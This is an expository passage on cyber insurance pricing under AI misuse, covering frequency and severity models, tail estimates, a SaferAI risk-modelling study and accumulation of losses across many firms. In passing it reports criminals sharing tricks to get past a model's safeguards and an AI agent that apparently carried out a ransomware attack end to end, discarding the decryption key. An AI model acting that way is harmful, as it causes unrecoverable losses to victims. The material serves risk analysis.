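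A criminal who misuses a model is the same kind of adapting opponent that cyber insurers already face. When one lie stops working, the criminal will look for another, so last quarter's test results may be out of date. Trout expects AI insurance to face fewer such opponents than cyber insurance does, because many AI losses are accidents, but that argument is harder to make for misuse.

The AI company's insurer may not want the best precautions, because it pays only when the company is liable. Suppose ten attacks like the invented one cost victims $150 million in total each year, and victims have a 10% chance of recovering their losses from the AI company. The insurer then expects to pay $15 million a year. If a stricter identity check costs $10 million a year and prevents half the attacks, victims save $75 million but the insurer saves only $7.5 million, so it couldn't cut the premium by enough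 to cover the cost of the check. Leaving out legal costs, the insurer's savings would cover the check only if the chance of recovery were above about 13%.

The victims' own insurers would gain much more from the check, but they have no contract with the AI company and can't require it. Trout gives the example of a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood, so it benefits when making one house safer also protects the houses around it. An insurer that covered both an AI company and many of its potential victims would benefit in a similar way. Otherwise, better terms for AI companies depend largely on courts or legislators making them pay for misuse more often, which Trout also wants. He and his critics agree that the law should require AI companies to disclose more, and an insurer would need that information whichever side is right about insurance's effect on safety.

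## Modelling how often losses happen and how large they are

After scanning a firm's network and asking about its backups, an insurer still has to use what it learned to set a price. Actuaries do this by estimating two quantities, which Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) calls frequency, the number of claims per policy, and severity, the average cost per claim. AI could change either one alone, and an insurer would notice one of these changes much sooner than the other.

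### The standard model

An insurer's total loss for a year is a sum in which the number of terms is itself random:

*S* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ + … (*N* terms)

*N* is the number of attacks that cause a loss, and each *X* is the cost of one attack. If the sizes don't depend on the number, the expected total is a simple product:

E[*S*] = E[*N*] × E[*X*]

E[ ] means the average over all the ways the year might go.

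Actuaries often draw *N* from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady rate. If an insurer expects 30 attacks in a year, the Poisson standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5, and a year with 45 or more attacks should happen less than once a century. Real attacks come in bursts, so many actuaries prefer the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter that lets the rate vary from year to year. With a moderate amount of variation, the standard deviation doubles to about 11, and a year with 45 or more attacks should happen about once a decade.

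The sizes need a lopsided distribution, because most cyber losses are small and a few are enormous. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. It has two parameters. The median *m* is the size that half of the losses exceed, and σ (sigma) measures the spread. The mean is:

E[*X*] = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

With σ = 2, about two-thirds of losses fall between a seventh of the median and seven times the median. The mean is 7.4 times the median, and only 16% of losses are larger than the mean.

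Actuaries often use a Pareto distribution for the largest losses. Among losses above a threshold *c*, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is (*c*/*x*)^α, where α is called the tail index and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, doubling *x* cuts that chance to a quarter. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. No firm can lose an infinite amount, but the average of past claims does not settle at a stable value, because sooner or later a new record loss is bigger than most of the earlier ones combined.

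### What studies find about the tail

The largest public source on incident costs is the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on a database of more than 150,000 incidents. Most of them have no loss figure. Among incidents from 2015 to 2024 with a loss figure, the median loss was $603,000, the mean was $14 million (23 times the median), and one in twenty losses exceeded $32 million.

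If the losses are lognormal, a median and one extreme value are enough to estimate σ. The next table gives these estimates for Cyentia's figures by company revenue and for the claims in Verizon's study.

| Losses | Median | Extreme loss | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, US claims of all sizes | $83,000 | $5m (1 in 40) | 2.1 |
| Cyentia, revenue under $100m | $357,000 | $9.1m (1 in 20) | 2.0 |
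| Cyentia, $100m to $1bn | $467,000 | $12.3m (1 in 20) | 2.0 |
| Cyentia, $1bn to $10bn | $1.8m | $61.8m (1 in 20) | 2.1 |
| Cyentia, over $10bn | $2.2m | $266m (1 in 20) | 2.9 |

σ is close to 2 for most firms, but not for the largest companies. Their insurance limits are also well below their most expensive losses. Large US companies have about $120 million of cyber cover on average, according to Digital Insurance, but one in twenty of the incidents that Cyentia recorded at companies with over $10 billion in revenue cost more than twice that.

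Several academic studies find that cyber losses have a tail so heavy that the mean is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020), which put α between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and also found values below 1, largely regardless of business sector. It warns that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

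The two kinds of tail are hard to tell apart in Verizon's figures, where one claim in ten exceeded $920,000 and one in forty exceeded $5 million. A Pareto tail through those two points has an α of 0.82, and therefore an infinite mean, but a lognormal with σ = 2 fits them about as well. The two curves differ much only for larger losses. About one claim in 5,000 exceeds $100 million under the lognormal, compared with about one in 470 under the Pareto.

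Some evidence suggests that the true distribution has a heavier tail than the lognormal. Verizon did not publish the average of its claims but put it in the seven figures, whereas a lognormal with the same median and σ = 2 would have an average of $613,000. Claims involving the software supply chain, in which an attacker or a bug reaches many firms through one supplier's program, have a particularly long tail. They make up 2% of the claims and have a median of about $253,000, but the largest 2.5% of them exceeded $100 million. The amounts above $100 million are policy limits, so the victims lost more.

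The academic estimates may also exaggerate the tail, for two reasons. First, large losses are more likely to become public. Cyentia compared its 2024 data with incidents that a news-monitoring service had found for the same year, and the median loss was $950,000 in Cyentia's data and $28.5 million in the news. Second, pooling different kinds of firm makes a tail look heavier. Cyentia's figures give a σ of about 2.4 for all firms together but only about 2 within each of the three lower revenue bands, so part of the apparent tail comes from differences in firm size.

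Insurers can also sell cover for losses with an infinite mean. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* reports an α of about 0.9 for marine losses at a French insurer, and insurers have sold marine cover for centuries. Policy limits make this possible, because an insurer that can't pay more than $5 million per policy doesn't need to know whether the worst loss is $100 million or $1 billion.

Both approaches assume that the past distribution will continue. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which fits a heavy-tailed model to damages from a database of cybercrime complaints, treats the amounts as statistically stable over time. In Verizon's insurance claims data, however, the median rose from roughly $60,000 to $110,000 between 2019 and 2024, and the level that one claim in forty exceeded rose from $2.44 million to $5.14 million. Losses of all sizes grew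 by a similar factor, so σ hardly changed, going from about 1.9 to 2.0.

### An invented portfolio

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms roughly the size of the parts maker. Each year 3% of them suffer an attack that causes a loss, and the losses are lognormal with a median of $0.3 million and σ = 2.

The median lies between Verizon's $96,000 for firms of this size and Cyentia's $467,000. Published estimates of frequency vary even more. Coalition's policyholders filed claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance, but those policyholders include many small businesses. Coalition (2026) reports that firms with more than $100 million in revenue claimed five times as often as smaller ones. Cyentia estimates that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of an incident in a year, and a manufacturer 11.2%. Cyentia's figures are deliberately high, since it calculates them only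 from organisations that have had at least one incident.

The mean loss is $0.3 million × e², or $2.2 million, and the expected loss per firm is 3% of that:

0.03 × $2.217 million = $66,500

The expected total loss for the whole portfolio is $66.5 million a year from 30 attacks. If every attack cost the same, the standard deviation of the yearly total would be about 18% of that amount. With these lognormal losses, it is about 135%, or $90 million.

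Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from a few attacks. On average, 4% of the attacks cost more than $10 million, and they account for 60% of the losses. Losses from real claims are at least as concentrated. Resilience (2026) found that ransomware made up 5.8% of its claims but 73% of its losses in the first half of 2026.

The 4% of attacks that cause losses over $10 million come to about 1.2 a year, so the insurer will have none in about three years out of ten. In those years its losses will average about $27 million, 40% of the expected annual total. An insurer could have two or three such years in a row, conclude that it is charging too much, and cut its prices.

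Now suppose that AI doubles the frequency to 6% and raises σ to 2.2, leaving the median at $0.3 million. Half of all attacks still cost less than $0.3 million, but the level that one attack in 100 exceeds goes from $31 million to $50 million. The mean loss rises to $3.37 million, and the expected loss per firm becomes:

0.06 × $3.374 million = $202,000

This is three times the original figure, because doubling the frequency doubles the expected loss and the small change in σ multiplies it by another 1.5.

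The change in frequency has some support, because several insurers reported a surge in claims in autumn 2026. The change in σ is a guess, based on the idea that an attacker with a good agent can reach more of a victim's machines and do more damage in the worst cases. AI could also reduce the average loss by making it worthwhile to attack firms that were previously too small. Suppose the 30 additional attacks each year have a median loss of only $0.1 million and the same σ of 2. The frequency doubles, but the expected total rises by only a third, from $66.5 million to $88.7 million, and the average loss per attack falls from $2.2 million to $1.5 million. An insurer that looked only at its average claim might think attacks were becoming less dangerous.

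### The effect of a policy limit

With a policy limit of *L*, the insurer pays *X* or *L*, whichever is smaller. The average payment is written E[min(*X*, *L*)], and for lognormal losses it is:

E[min(*X*, *L*)] = E[*X*] × Φ((ln(*L*/*m*) − σ²)/σ) + *L* × (1 − Φ(ln(*L*/*m*)/σ))

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The first part of the formula comes from losses that the insurer pays in full, and the second comes from losses that reach the limit. With a limit of $5 million and the original σ of 2, the two parts are $0.61 million and $0.40 million, so the average payment per loss is $1.01 million, less than half the mean loss.

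| | Before | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year per 1,000 firms | 30 | 60 | 2 times |
| Mean loss per attack | $2.22m | $3.37m | 1.5 times |
| Expected loss per firm | $66,500 | $202,400 | 3.0 times |
| Part the insurer pays ($5m limit, no retention) | $30,400 | $66,300 | 2.2 times |
| Part the firm bears | $36,100 | $136,100 | 3.8 times |

The insurer's cost roughly doubles because it pays for the extra attacks but is mostly protected from the larger ones. The firms bear almost all of the cost of the change in σ. If AI does make the worst attacks worse, insurers' accounts may therefore look fairly healthy while their customers' uninsured losses nearly quadruple.

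Because of the limit, policyholders can also seem well protected on one measure and badly protected on another. The broker Willis considers 90% of average first-party losses adequately covered, according to Insurance Journal. In the invented portfolio before AI, a $5 million limit covers 92% of attacks in full but only 46% of the money lost.

A retention removes the bottom of each loss, as a limit removes the top. With the parts maker's $250,000 retention and $3 million limit, the insurer pays the part of each loss between $250,000 and $3.25 million, so its average payment is E[min(*X*, $3.25m)] − E[min(*X*, $0.25m)], or $0.67 million. At a frequency of 3%, the expected cost is about $20,000 per firm, and the AI assumptions raise it to about $44,000. With a loading of 50%, the premium rises from $30,000 to about $65,000. The parts maker's own loss of $4.28 million was large but not extraordinary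 in this model, in which about one attack in 11 costs more.

### How much 30 claims can tell an insurer

The insurer in this example doesn't know σ and has to estimate it from claims. After one year it has about 30. The standard error of σ, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is approximately σ/√(2*n*) for *n* claims, or 0.26 here. If the true value is 2, the estimate could easily be 1.74 or 2.26, and the mean is very sensitive to it:

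- σ = 1.74 gives a mean loss of about $1.4 million
- σ = 2.26 gives a mean loss of about $3.8 million

The insurer also has to estimate the median, and the error in that estimate widens the range to between $1.2 million and $4.2 million. To know the mean within about 10%, it would need roughly 1,200 claims, or 40 years of data from this portfolio, and criminals' methods will change in that time.

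The insurer's costs are much easier to estimate. With a $5 million limit, the same error in σ changes the average payment only from $0.88 million to $1.13 million. Insurers can therefore price such a policy reasonably with little data, but nobody can say with much confidence how large a limit a firm needs.

The same problem affects how soon an insurer would notice AI's effect on losses. A jump from 30 attacks to 60 is more than five standard deviations if attacks follow a Poisson distribution, so the insurer would probably notice it within a year even if attacks come in bursts. But the change in σ from 2 to 2.2 is smaller than the error in a one-year estimate. To be reasonably sure of that change, the insurer would need about 440 claims from before it and 440 from after.

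Pooling claims among insurers provides more data, but a larger dataset can still miss the tail. In Verizon's study, about 0.7% of claims reached the policy limit, so the true losses could be any amount above it. If those claims were mostly large ones, they could make up about a quarter of the top 2.5% of claims, which determine the shape of the tail.

Definitions also matter when frequency and severity figures come from different sources. Verizon calculated its severity figures only from claims that led to a payment or a reserve. At Coalition, 64% of closed claims in 2025 cost the policyholder nothing out of pocket. An actuary who multiplied the frequency of all claims by the average size of paid claims would overestimate total losses.

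### Modelling without a history

When past claims are scarce or out of date, actuaries can estimate the frequency and severity of losses from their component parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for AI, borrowing from nuclear power and other industries that had to estimate the risk of accidents they had rarely or never seen.

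Modellers first write down scenarios, such as a criminal group using ransomware against small firms, and divide each into events that must all happen before anyone loses money. They then give each event a probability. Where there are no records, they ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, because experts are often unsure and the uncertainty affects the result.

Suppose an expert's best guess is that AI will double the number of attacks, with a lowest plausible figure of no change and a highest of six times as many. One common way to turn three such numbers into a mean is the PERT formula:

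(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6 = (1 + 8 + 6) ÷ 6 = 2.5

The mean is higher than the best guess because the range extends further upwards. An insurer that used only the best guess would undercharge.

Bayesian updating then combines the expert estimate with claims as they arrive. The insurer decides how much data the estimate should count for. Suppose it expects 6% of firms to be attacked in a year, and gives this estimate the same weight as observing 500 firms for a year and seeing 30 attacks. It then insures 1,000 firms for a year and sees 40 attacks. Under the usual model for Poisson counts, the new estimate is (30 + 40) ÷ (500 + 1,000), or 4.7%. If the insurer had given the expert estimate as much weight as data from 5,000 firms, the estimate would have fallen only to 5.7%.

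Both that weight and the weight given to the insurer's own older claims are matters of judgment. An insurer that weights claims from 2023 and late 2026 equally will react slowly to a new kind of attacker. If it ignores the older claims, it has only a few months of data and will overreact to a single bad month.

### SaferAI's study

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed public attempt to estimate AI's effect on cyber losses this way. Murray and several of the other researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. They applied the method to nine scenarios and graded attackers from 1, for amateurs, to 5, for the top operations of the most capable states.

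| Scenario | Attacker's grade | Expected yearly harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and payment fraud | 1 | Higher, with the largest relative rise |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a firm's systems with traffic | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Lower |
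| Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

For each scenario, the expected yearly harm is the product of four risk factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. In actuarial terms, the first three make up frequency and the last is severity. Because the factors multiply, modest increases in several of them can greatly increase the harm. If AI brought in 40% more attackers, each attacker made 10% more attempts, and the success rate rose by 30%, the number of successful attacks would double, as it does in the invented portfolio.

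The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, because the model assumes that failing at any one ends the attack. With five steps that each work 55% of the time, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If AI raises the chance for each step to 65%, the attack succeeds 12% of the time. The assumption is a simplification, since real attackers often partly succeed at a step and carry on.

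Murray and colleagues first estimated the four factors for a world without useful AI, using police, government and industry data, mostly from the previous two or three years. To link what an AI system can do to what a criminal could do with it, they then used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software weaknesses for which companies had paid rewards.

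The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked experts how likely criminals would be to succeed at a given step of an attack if they had an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and gave a second set of answers.

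This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For all the scenarios, the researchers told copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

Finally, they combined the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible yearly harm. Each draw uses only one expert because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a draw would average out these differences and make the result look more certain than it is.

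#### Results

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Which of the four factors contributed most varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. A system able to solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks raised the expected harm further.

The two scenarios in which AI lowered the harm deserve some suspicion. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That is possible, but a capable intelligence service would surely stop using a tool that made its attacks less effective. Murray and colleagues point out that part of the apparent fall may also come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The estimates for the world without AI had wide ranges that extended far upwards, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the PERT example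 above, replacing the range of 1 to 6 with one of 1.5 to 2.5 lowers the mean from 2.5 to 2 without changing the best guess.

The small-firm ransomware scenario is the most useful test because it is the only one with both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for the rise in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Only the humans gave more weight to extreme outcomes as AI became more capable.

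If the human experts are right, the study understates AI's effect in the other eight scenarios, perhaps by a lot. But they were a small group of nine people who had accepted an invitation, and their answers weren't always consistent. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of their estimate for a world without it. The researchers also checked whether experts who disagreed most with the group gave wider ranges, as they should if they respect their colleagues' opinions. Some did, but others gave ranges that were hardly wider.

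Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and recommend the results only for comparisons, such as which kinds of attack AI helps most. An insurer has further reasons to follow that advice. The model estimates harm to the whole world, while an insurer needs to estimate harm to its own customers, up to their policy limits. The model leaves out any improvement in defences, which probably makes its estimates too high. It also uses experts' estimates of averages and doesn't model the tail of the damage separately, although 60% of the money in a portfolio like the invented one can depend on the tail.

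The model also assumes that criminals have full use of the AI system's abilities. Murray and colleagues note that they could multiply by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but left this out because determined attackers usually could. For an AI company's liability insurer, that chance would be the most important number in the model, because it is the one the company can control most.

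#### The benchmark baseline today

The study's "late 2025" setting is already out of date. It assumed a system that could solve 55% of Cybench, the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% of BountyBench. Scores were already rising quickly then, since GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. At-Bay describes how, in 2026, Claude Mythos found thousands of severe, unknown software flaws within weeks, including one that human auditors had missed for 27 years. Mythos is therefore far more capable than the system the study assumed.

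The most capable setting, in which AI solves even the study's hardest tasks, is therefore probably a better guide to the strongest models of late 2026. But many criminals don't have those models. The attackers in Anthropic's 2026 reports used weaker ones, and open-weight models are some months behind the strongest. The models these criminals use probably fall between the study's two settings and get closer to the more capable one each month.

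Because the experts answered for every level of difficulty in advance, an insurer could move to the higher setting without asking them again. But once models solve every task, the benchmarks can't distinguish a system that barely solves them from one that solves them easily. The researchers would then have to choose harder tests and repeat the interviews.

### Insurers' projections

Insurers' published projections are mainly about frequency. Coalition warned in November 2026 that AI could raise claims and premiums as email compromise and financial fraud become more common (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*). These claims cost less on average than ransomware claims. Using Coalition's 2025 averages, if email compromise and transfer fraud both doubled in frequency at the same average cost, the expected loss per policyholder from the three main types of claim would rise from $1,557 to $2,276, or 46%.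 An 86% increase in the frequency of ransomware alone would have the same effect.

Recent trends are a poor basis for any projection because they differ between insurers. Coalition's claims became 3% more frequent in 2025, but their average size fell 19%, so its expected loss per policyholder fell by about 17%. At-Bay's claims became 7% more frequent and reached a record average of $221,000, according to Help Net Security. Both insurers have data from more than 100,000 policies. At-Bay's average ransomware loss rose 16%, and among firms with less than $25 million in revenue it rose 40%, to $422,000. The rise among these smaller firms is consistent with criminals putting more effort into small victims, but a few very large claims could also account for much of it.

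At-Bay also suggests that AI could expand attackers' capabilities tenfold. The effect on claims is unclear because capability isn't an input to the standard model. If successful attacks also rose tenfold, 30% of the firms in the invented portfolio would suffer one each year. The insurer would expect to pay about $304,000 per firm under a $5 million limit, and few firms with $150 million in revenue would buy cover at that price. More likely, most of the added capability would go into attempts that fail or attacks on uninsured firms.

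Swiss Re expects AI to amplify losses that insurers already know rather than create new kinds, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026). It puts the world's cyber premiums at $16.4 billion in 2026, growing about 5% a year. Growth that slow could absorb little of the rise in claims in the invented portfolio's AI scenario. If insurers now pay out 60 cents of each premium dollar, their claims come to $9.8 billion. A 2.2-fold rise would take that to about $21.6 billion, more than all the premiums they collect. Insurers could raise prices at renewal, but they would have to cover the first bad year's shortfall from their capital.

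CyberCube (2026) argues that insurers should think differently about severity because AI shortens the time between a break-in and the disruption that follows, sometimes to less than the victim needs to detect and contain the intruder. In those cases, the cost of an interruption depends more on how fast the firm can recover. CyberCube has also grouped AI-driven losses into six families of events, some of which overlap with ordinary cyber losses, to help insurers work out which policies each family would affect.

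An insurer could build the recovery argument into a severity model without any past claims. The parts maker's losses other than lost profit came to $2.80 million, and each day without production cost $164,000, so:

loss = $2.80 million + $164,000 × days stopped

| Days stopped | Loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | $3.29m |
| 9 | $4.28m |
| 21 | $6.25m |

In practice, the fixed part would also grow with the length of the stoppage, because overtime and late deliveries add up. But the formula replaces a question nobody can answer, how heavy the tail of future AI attacks will be, with one an insurer can investigate before it sells the policy. The insurer can ask the firm to restore its production servers from backups on a quiet weekend and time it.

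## Many victims at once, and who can carry the largest losses

An insurer that measures how long its customers take to recover can estimate what one stopped factory will cost, but not how many factories will stop in the same month. Insurers call it accumulation when one cause produces losses under many policies.

### Why attacks may arrive together

Many firms run the same software, so a flaw in it exposes all of them at once. Criminals used to need months to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack, and careful firms had installed the fix by then. AI is cutting that time to hours, according to Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report from the modelling firm CyberCube. They also expect programmers who work with AI to use the same code libraries, so a single flaw would reach more firms.

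The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industry’s Glass Jaw?* suggests that actuaries revisit the frequencies in their catastrophe models, because attackers with a model like Claude Mythos might find flaws before firms or their suppliers can fix them. It compares the possible change to the rise of ransomware, which raised yearly insured losses from $500 million in 2019 to between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025.

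Attackers can reach many firms without a new flaw. In January and February 2026, an unsophisticated attacker with AI tools got into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls, which guard the edge of a firm's network, in at least 55 countries. Laux and colleagues report that the attacker relied on weak passwords with no second proof of identity and exploited no software flaw.

In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig reported a ransomware attack that it believes an AI agent carried out from beginning to end. The agent used a flaw that already had a fix and passwords that nobody had changed. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss point out that many systems share these weaknesses, so a machine could cheaply repeat the attack against thousands of them. The agent also threw away the key to the data it had locked, so paying a ransom would have been useless, and the loss fell on cover for lost data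 and interrupted business.

Attackers who use the same model can also share tricks for getting past its safeguards. If the model is hosted, the AI company can stop all of these attackers by fixing one filter, so the surge in attacks may be short. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model. Either way, the victims compete for the same incident responders, so the cost of each claim rises with the number of claims. The standard actuarial model of frequency and severity assumes that the two are independent.

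Much of the writing on AI accumulation is about many firms depending on the same AI supplier, rather than about misuse. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one could cause losses at thousands of customers. An insurer can limit that exposure by counting how many policyholders use each model. Counting doesn't help with misuse, because the attacker chooses the model and even a firm that uses no AI can be a victim.

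### What a small correlation does

Take the portfolio of 1,000 firms, each with a 3% chance of an attack in a year. The insurer expects 30 attacks. The standard deviation of that number is:

√(*np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

Here *n* is the number of firms, *p* is the yearly chance of an attack, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between any two firms. If the attacks are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is √29.1, or about 5. If *ρ* is 0.05, it is √(29.1 × 50.95), or about 39.

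A correlation of 0.05 means that if one firm suffers an attack, the chance that any other particular firm suffers one in the same year rises from 3% to 7.9%. This effect is small for any one pair of firms, but each firm is correlated with 999 others, so the effects add up.

This correlation would arise, for example, if 19 of every 20 years were ordinary and one was very bad. The table uses the parts maker's policy terms, under which the insurer pays an average of $0.67 million per attack and charges each firm $30,000.

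| | Ordinary year | Bad year (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms attacked | 21 | 196 |
| Claims the insurer pays | $14m | $131m |
| Premiums it collects | $30m | $30m |

The average is still 30 attacks a year, but no actual year looks like that. The insurer has a 60% chance of going ten years without a bad one. In that case, it would see about 21 attacks a year, conclude that its price was too high, and perhaps cut the premium from $30,000 to $21,000. When the bad year came, it would owe claims worth more than six years of premiums.

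Nobody knows the real correlation between losses. The jump in claims in October 2026 suggests that it isn't zero, but one month is far too little data to measure it. The jump appeared both at Japanese insurers and among Marsh's clients, which is a worry for reinsurers, who rely on good years in one country to offset bad ones in another. CSIS argues that a failure of one widely used model would defeat this kind of pooling, as terrorism or a pandemic can.

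### One event or twelve

Reinsurers often cover an insurer's losses from a single event above an agreed amount, so a lot of money can depend on what counts as one event. Suppose one insurer covers all 12 firms that the invented attacker broke into and pays each $3 million, or $36 million in total. Its reinsurance covers losses above $10 million per event.

If the 12 break-ins are one event, the insurer bears the first $10 million and recovers the remaining $26 million. If they are 12 events, each $3 million loss is below $10 million, so the insurer recovers nothing.

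The insurer doesn't always want the losses to count as one event, because reinsurance also has a limit per event. Suppose the reinsurer pays at most $20 million per event above the first $10 million, and an attacker breaks into 30 of the insurer's customers, costing the insurer $90 million. The insurer recovers $20 million if this counts as one event. If it counts as two events of $45 million each, the insurer recovers $40 million, provided the contract lets it use the limit twice.

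Courts have settled this kind of dispute before. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center had about $3.5 billion of property cover per event and argued that the two plane crashes were two events. Juries found one event for insurers whose wording grouped losses from a series of similar causes, and two events for nine insurers whose wording didn't define the term. He could recover at most about $4.6 billion.

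Contracts mainly use two tests, a common cause and a time window. The common cause can be defined broadly or narrowly. In *Axa v. Field* (1996), Britain's highest court held that an event is something that happens at a particular time and place, while an "originating cause" can be a continuing state of affairs. An attacker's plan to rob 40 firms could therefore be an originating cause without being an event.

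Time windows come from property insurance, where a contract might group all storm damage within 72 hours. They work poorly for slow attacks. If the 12 break-ins were spread evenly over 21 days, no 72-hour window would include more than two, and the insurer would recover nothing. A 168-hour window would produce three events of four firms each. Each event would cost $12 million, and the insurer would recover $2 million on each, or $6 million in total.

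The contract also has to state when the time window starts. If the attacker broke into the 12 firms over three weeks but disabled all their servers on the same night, a window that starts with the damage would include all 12 losses.

| What happened | Narrow test: one event? | Broad test: one originating cause? | Effect of a time window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker breaks into 12 firms | Arguable, because he attacked each separately | Probably | Splits the loss if he is slow |
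| Many attackers use one model | Probably not | Arguable if they all used the same trick | Splits the loss, because they act for months |
| Many attackers use one software flaw | Arguable | Probably | Depends on how fast firms install the fix |

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise insurers to consider naming in the contract the factors that make several losses count as one. For misuse, a shared software flaw is probably the best factor to name, because investigators can often identify it from the victims' logs. A shared attacker is harder to prove, and a shared model is harder still, because the AI companies hold the records, if any exist.

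An insurer can avoid the question of whether its losses had a single cause by buying reinsurance that pays when its total claims for the year exceed a set amount. But the reinsurer then also takes on ordinary bad luck and the insurer's pricing mistakes, so it will charge more or offer less cover.

### How bad a catastrophe could be

Laux and colleagues offer a way to think about AI catastrophes but no loss figures, so an insurer would have to supply its own probabilities and amounts to estimate losses. They describe an accumulation event as having an attacker or other actor, a method, a shared technology through which the damage spreads, and an impact. They also sort AI losses into six families, one of which covers failures of AI suppliers. Misuse mostly belongs to another, adversarial exploitation, which includes fake video calls that target one firm and AI-enabled worms (programs that copy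 themselves from machine to machine) that could reach many firms at once.

The best-known large estimate comes from Lloyd's (2023), which modelled a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system that disrupts business around the world. The attack would cost the global economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States, $470 billion in China and $200 billion in Japan. That is more than 200 times the $16.4 billion in premiums that Swiss Re expects cyber insurers to collect worldwide in 2026. Lloyd's said insurance would cover only a small portion of this economic damage, according to Carrier Management (2023).

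Estimates of insured losses are much smaller. An older study estimated that insurers have a 1% chance of losing more than $14.6 billion in a given year, according to Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019). The study assumed a portfolio of only $2.6 billion, far smaller than today's market. In its costliest scenario, a leading operating system provider loses its users' data, and business interruption makes up 94.4% of the insured cost, Insurance Journal reported. That scenario was also the least likely, expected less than once in 300 years.

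#### Recent outages

Real events have cost insurers much less than these scenarios would. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, and Teams and other products went down or slowed in 74 countries. Bracewell's *You Haven’t Got Mail* (2026) traces the failure to a software defect that had run unnoticed for more than three months. Under heavy load, the defect made servers stop responding. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers, and more than 80% of them eventually failed. Microsoft took about 36 hours to restore service for everyone.

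The table compares estimates of insured losses from that outage and two earlier ones. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and in October 2025 part of Amazon's cloud service failed.

| Outage | Who made the estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CyberCube | $400m to $1.5bn |
| Amazon, 2025 | CyberCube | $38m to $581m |
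| Amazon, 2025, US only | Moody's | $22m on average, 95% chance of under $76m |
| Microsoft, 2026 | CyberCube | Under $100m, at most $350m |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Morningstar DBRS | $300m to $500m |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Kovrr | Up to $700m |

The CrowdStrike figures are from Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). The Amazon figures are from CyberCube and from Ali, in *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage*. The Microsoft figures are from Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* and Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026). The Microsoft estimates differ by a factor of at least seven, even though the length of the outage and the services that failed were known.

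Policy wording kept insured losses from the Microsoft outage low. Some cyber policies pay only for malicious attacks, and others start cover only after a waiting period, about four hours for small firms and 12 or more for large ones. Firms also have to prove that they lost sales rather than delayed them. finanzen.at's *Microsoft-Ausfall und die Folgen* (2026) reported that total economic damage could reach several billion dollars, so insurers may pay only a small part.

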